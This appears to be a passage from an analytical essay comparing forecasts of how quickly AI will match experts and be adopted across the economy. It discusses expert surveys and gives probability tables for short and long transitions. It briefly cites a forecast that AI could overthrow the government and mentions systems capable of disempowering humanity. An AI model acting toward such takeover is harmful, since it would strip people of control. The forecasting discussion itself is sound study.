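| Patel, November 2026 | none | AI equals the best experts in every field | by 2030 | arrival |
| Christiano, November 2026 | none | AI could overthrow the government | 1 in 3 within a year | arrival |
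| Erdil, November 2026 | none | full automation | median 2040 | arrival |

Forecasts for AI's use are much longer than forecasts for its ability. Davidson, the only forecaster in the table who estimated both, expected about three years for ability and ten for use, provided that AI does what people want. He gave three reasons for the difference: technologies usually spread slowly, workers and organisations will try to block systems that would replace them, and people will be wary of handing over decisions even to AI that seems safe. He was not confident in the ten-year estimate.

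Davidson's two figures fit the rule for combining delays. On a bell-shaped curve, going from 20% to 95% takes nearly as long as going from 10% to 90%. If ability spans about 3 years and use spans about 10, adoption lags unrelated to ability must span about 9.5 years. Narayanan's couple of decades would need lags that span almost the full 20 years. Narayanan and Kapoor give much the same causes as Davidson, and their estimate is only about twice as long as his, whereas both estimates are more than a hundred times as long as Yudkowsky's month.

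A forecast of when the transition will end also limits how long it can last. If AI today could readily automate less than 20% of cognitive tasks, the estimate of the AI Futures Project's least bullish member implies at least a 35% chance that nearly all of the remaining transition will happen in about 14 months. Erdil is often cited as expecting slow progress, but his median of 2040 implies at least even odds that the transition will take no more than about 14 years. If AI passed the 20% mark some time ago, the years since then must be added to these durations.

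Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects to how the AI Futures Project's forecast treats the step from automating AI research to matching experts in every field. METR measured progress towards automating AI research. Matching experts in other fields may also require data from those fields, which faster research inside an AI company does not supply. If so, AI research could be automated very quickly without shortening the rest of the transition. People who expect a long transition usually have that later part in mind, and Tadepalli notes that METR's evidence is no reason for them to change their view of it.

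### Surveys of experts

Surveys have mostly asked when AI will reach particular capabilities. In 2023, AI Impacts asked AI researchers when machines would be able to outperform people at every possible task, and the median answer was 2047. The median answer for when all human occupations would become fully automatable was 2116.

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that are better at every task could do every occupation, and the date for occupations should not be later than the date for tasks. The 69-year gap between the two dates is therefore not an estimate of how long the transition would take. Slow adoption does not explain the gap, because both questions are about what machines could do. The word "occupation" may bring to mind a whole person with colleagues, customers and responsibilities, while "task" suggests something small and well defined. The answers also changed a great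 deal depending on whether the survey asked for the probability of a milestone by a given year or the year by which it would reach a given probability. The AI Futures Project concludes that most experts have not thought deeply about such forecasts.

The gap still bears on the intuition that change takes decades, because it shows that the same specialists can hold both a fast view and a slow one, and that a single word can determine which they report.

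Economists and the people who build AI differ at least as much. In April 2025, Erdil contrasted Dario Amodei, who thought AI might surpass almost all humans at almost everything in two or three years, with the economist William Nordhaus, who thought it might take more than a hundred. Forecasts from prediction markets and forecasting sites were much closer to Amodei's, and an average of them at the end of 2025 gave even odds of human-level AI by 2030. All these figures are estimates of when such AI will arrive, not of how long the transition will take. Someone who expects it in a hundred years could still expect the transition to take only three years once it begins.

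### Which durations would be surprising but possible

An outcome is "surprising but possible" here if a forecaster gives it a probability between 5% and 20%. "Months" means less than a year, and "decades" means at least 20 years. Forecasters who publish a distribution rarely break it down beyond ten years, so the probability they give to more than ten years is an upper limit on their probability of decades.

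| Forecast | Under 1 year | Over 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson, cognitive tasks in the whole economy, 20% to 100% | 25% | 20% |
| The same, if full automation takes 10^31 FLOP instead of 10^36 | 40% | 10% |
| Davidson, tasks in AI research, 20% to 100% | 10% | 30% |
| Lifland, automated coding to superintelligence | 30% | at most 40% |

Davidson's main forecast for ability at cognitive tasks gives a 20% chance that the transition takes more than ten years, so one lasting decades would be surprising but possible at most. A transition of under a year would be unlikely but no great surprise. He gave about 10% to less than three months, which would make it surprising but possible, though he considered that number especially unreliable. The version of his forecast with the lower requirement makes months four times as likely as anything over ten years. That version is probably closer to what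 he would say with today's evidence, because AI has advanced much faster than he assumed.

The result is reversed if the transition is measured in AI research instead of the whole economy. Davidson expected AI to automate research early, so much of that automation would happen before AI could do 20% of tasks elsewhere. Counting from this earlier start makes a very short transition less likely and a long one more likely.

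Based on Lifland's figures, a shift that took only months would not be surprising either. Little can be inferred from them about a shift that took decades, because he gave no separate probability for the period after three years.

Christiano has put 10–20% on a change as abrupt as the one Yudkowsky imagines. He gave about 30% to a milder outcome, in which world output doubles in a single year before it has doubled over any four-year period. In his nearest equivalent forecast, from 2025, Erdil gave about a 10% chance that progress in algorithms will speed up tenfold for at least a few months within the next decade, while the world's stock of AI chips no more than doubles. He and Christiano disagree about a great deal, but both would have called a sudden explosion in software surprising but possible.

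No forecaster in the table has published a full distribution for the use of AI across the economy, which is what most people mean by the transition. Davidson's central estimate is about ten years, though by that estimate 20 would not be very surprising. Narayanan expects two decades and would be surprised by a transition of a few years unless something like self-improving AI broke the historical pattern.

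The use of AI might trail behind its abilities. Davidson gave about a 15% chance that AI would be adding less than $3 trillion a year to the world economy when the first systems capable of disempowering humanity appeared. That amount corresponds to automating roughly 6% of cognitive tasks, so the economic transition, usually measured from 10% to 90% automation, would not have begun.
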